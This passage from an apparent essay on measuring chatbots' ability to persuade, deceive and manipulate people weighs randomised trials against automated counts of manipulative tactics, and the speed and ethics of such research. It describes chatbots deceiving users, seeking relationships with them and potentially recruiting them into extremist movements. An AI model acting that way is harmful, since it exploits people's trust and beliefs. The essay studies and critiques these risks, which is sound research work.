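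The UK AI Security Institute has one of the largest programmes of any public body. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025) describes experiments with nearly 100,000 participants on deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking (a chatbot's attempts to form a bond with its user). Gausen says the team regards randomised trials as the gold standard because, although automated tests can spot persuasive arguments in a model's answers, the effect of those arguments depends on the reader, the reader's existing views and the context.

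In September 2025, AISI also published findings on ordinary use, from a large study of people who use AI to look for political information. Such research helps answer the exposure question, which AISI's persuasion experiments can't answer alone.

### Objections about speed and ethics

Critics could object that careful studies take too long when companies release new models every few months. Velez and colleagues began enrolling participants on 22 June 2026, closed their final survey on 1 October and dated their paper 25 November. Five months is fast for a field experiment but slow for the AI industry. Linch complains that studies before June 2026 had tested only models from 2024 and 2025.

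Faster tests, such as automated counts of manipulative tactics, can't replace experiments with people. Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used these tactics didn't consistently predict how successfully it changed beliefs or behaviour. A developer can use the counts to decide which models need closer study, but a low count doesn't show that a model is harmless.

Researchers can avoid much of the delay by keeping a preregistered design, a recruitment arrangement and a set of questions ready, then running the same experiment, with an older model for comparison, whenever a major model comes out. They could publish the immediate effect within weeks and add the follow-up results later.

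The slower measurements of exposure may also stay useful for longer. A new model can increase AI's persuasiveness overnight, but people's willingness to discuss politics with a chatbot probably changes more gradually. A campaign that gets replies from 1.7 per cent of voters won't necessarily get more replies by switching to a better model. Researchers could therefore measure exposure once or twice a year and combine it with newer estimates of persuasiveness, although a change in how people use AI would make the older exposure figures misleading.

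The ethical objection is harder to answer because the most realistic test of a fraudulent or extremist chatbot would let it lie to people who hadn't agreed to take part, with something serious at stake. Linch calls the Reddit test unethical but argues that this made it more realistic, because malicious persuaders won't follow research ethics either.

Linch is right about the realism, but secrecy didn't give the Reddit researchers a fair comparison with humans. They could have learned more from a better design without deceiving anyone further. Giving up ethical limits would remove only one of the obstacles to good evidence and give people a good reason to distrust researchers.

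Researchers can keep some of the realism while still obtaining consent. Velez and colleagues told participants that they might encounter persuasive information, but not what it would be about. Akbulut and colleagues used low-stakes tasks, then debriefed participants and required them to show they had understood. They consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment and hope that small effects can indicate larger risks. This compromise is reasonable, but nobody knows how well people's choices about a small bonus predict what they would do with their savings.

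Google DeepMind is exploring how to test manipulation ethically in conversations about deeply held personal beliefs. Some questions will probably remain off limits to experiments, such as how many people a chatbot could recruit into a violent movement. Investigators can study real cases after the fact, but these rarely have a control group, so the size of the effect is unknown, which is not evidence that it is small.

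Companies and governments can act before they have that evidence. A rule that stops a chatbot from impersonating a trauma counsellor has few downsides, so it would be sensible even if the effect of the impersonation were uncertain. A ban on all political conversations with AI would take something useful away from many people, so it would need much stronger evidence of harm.
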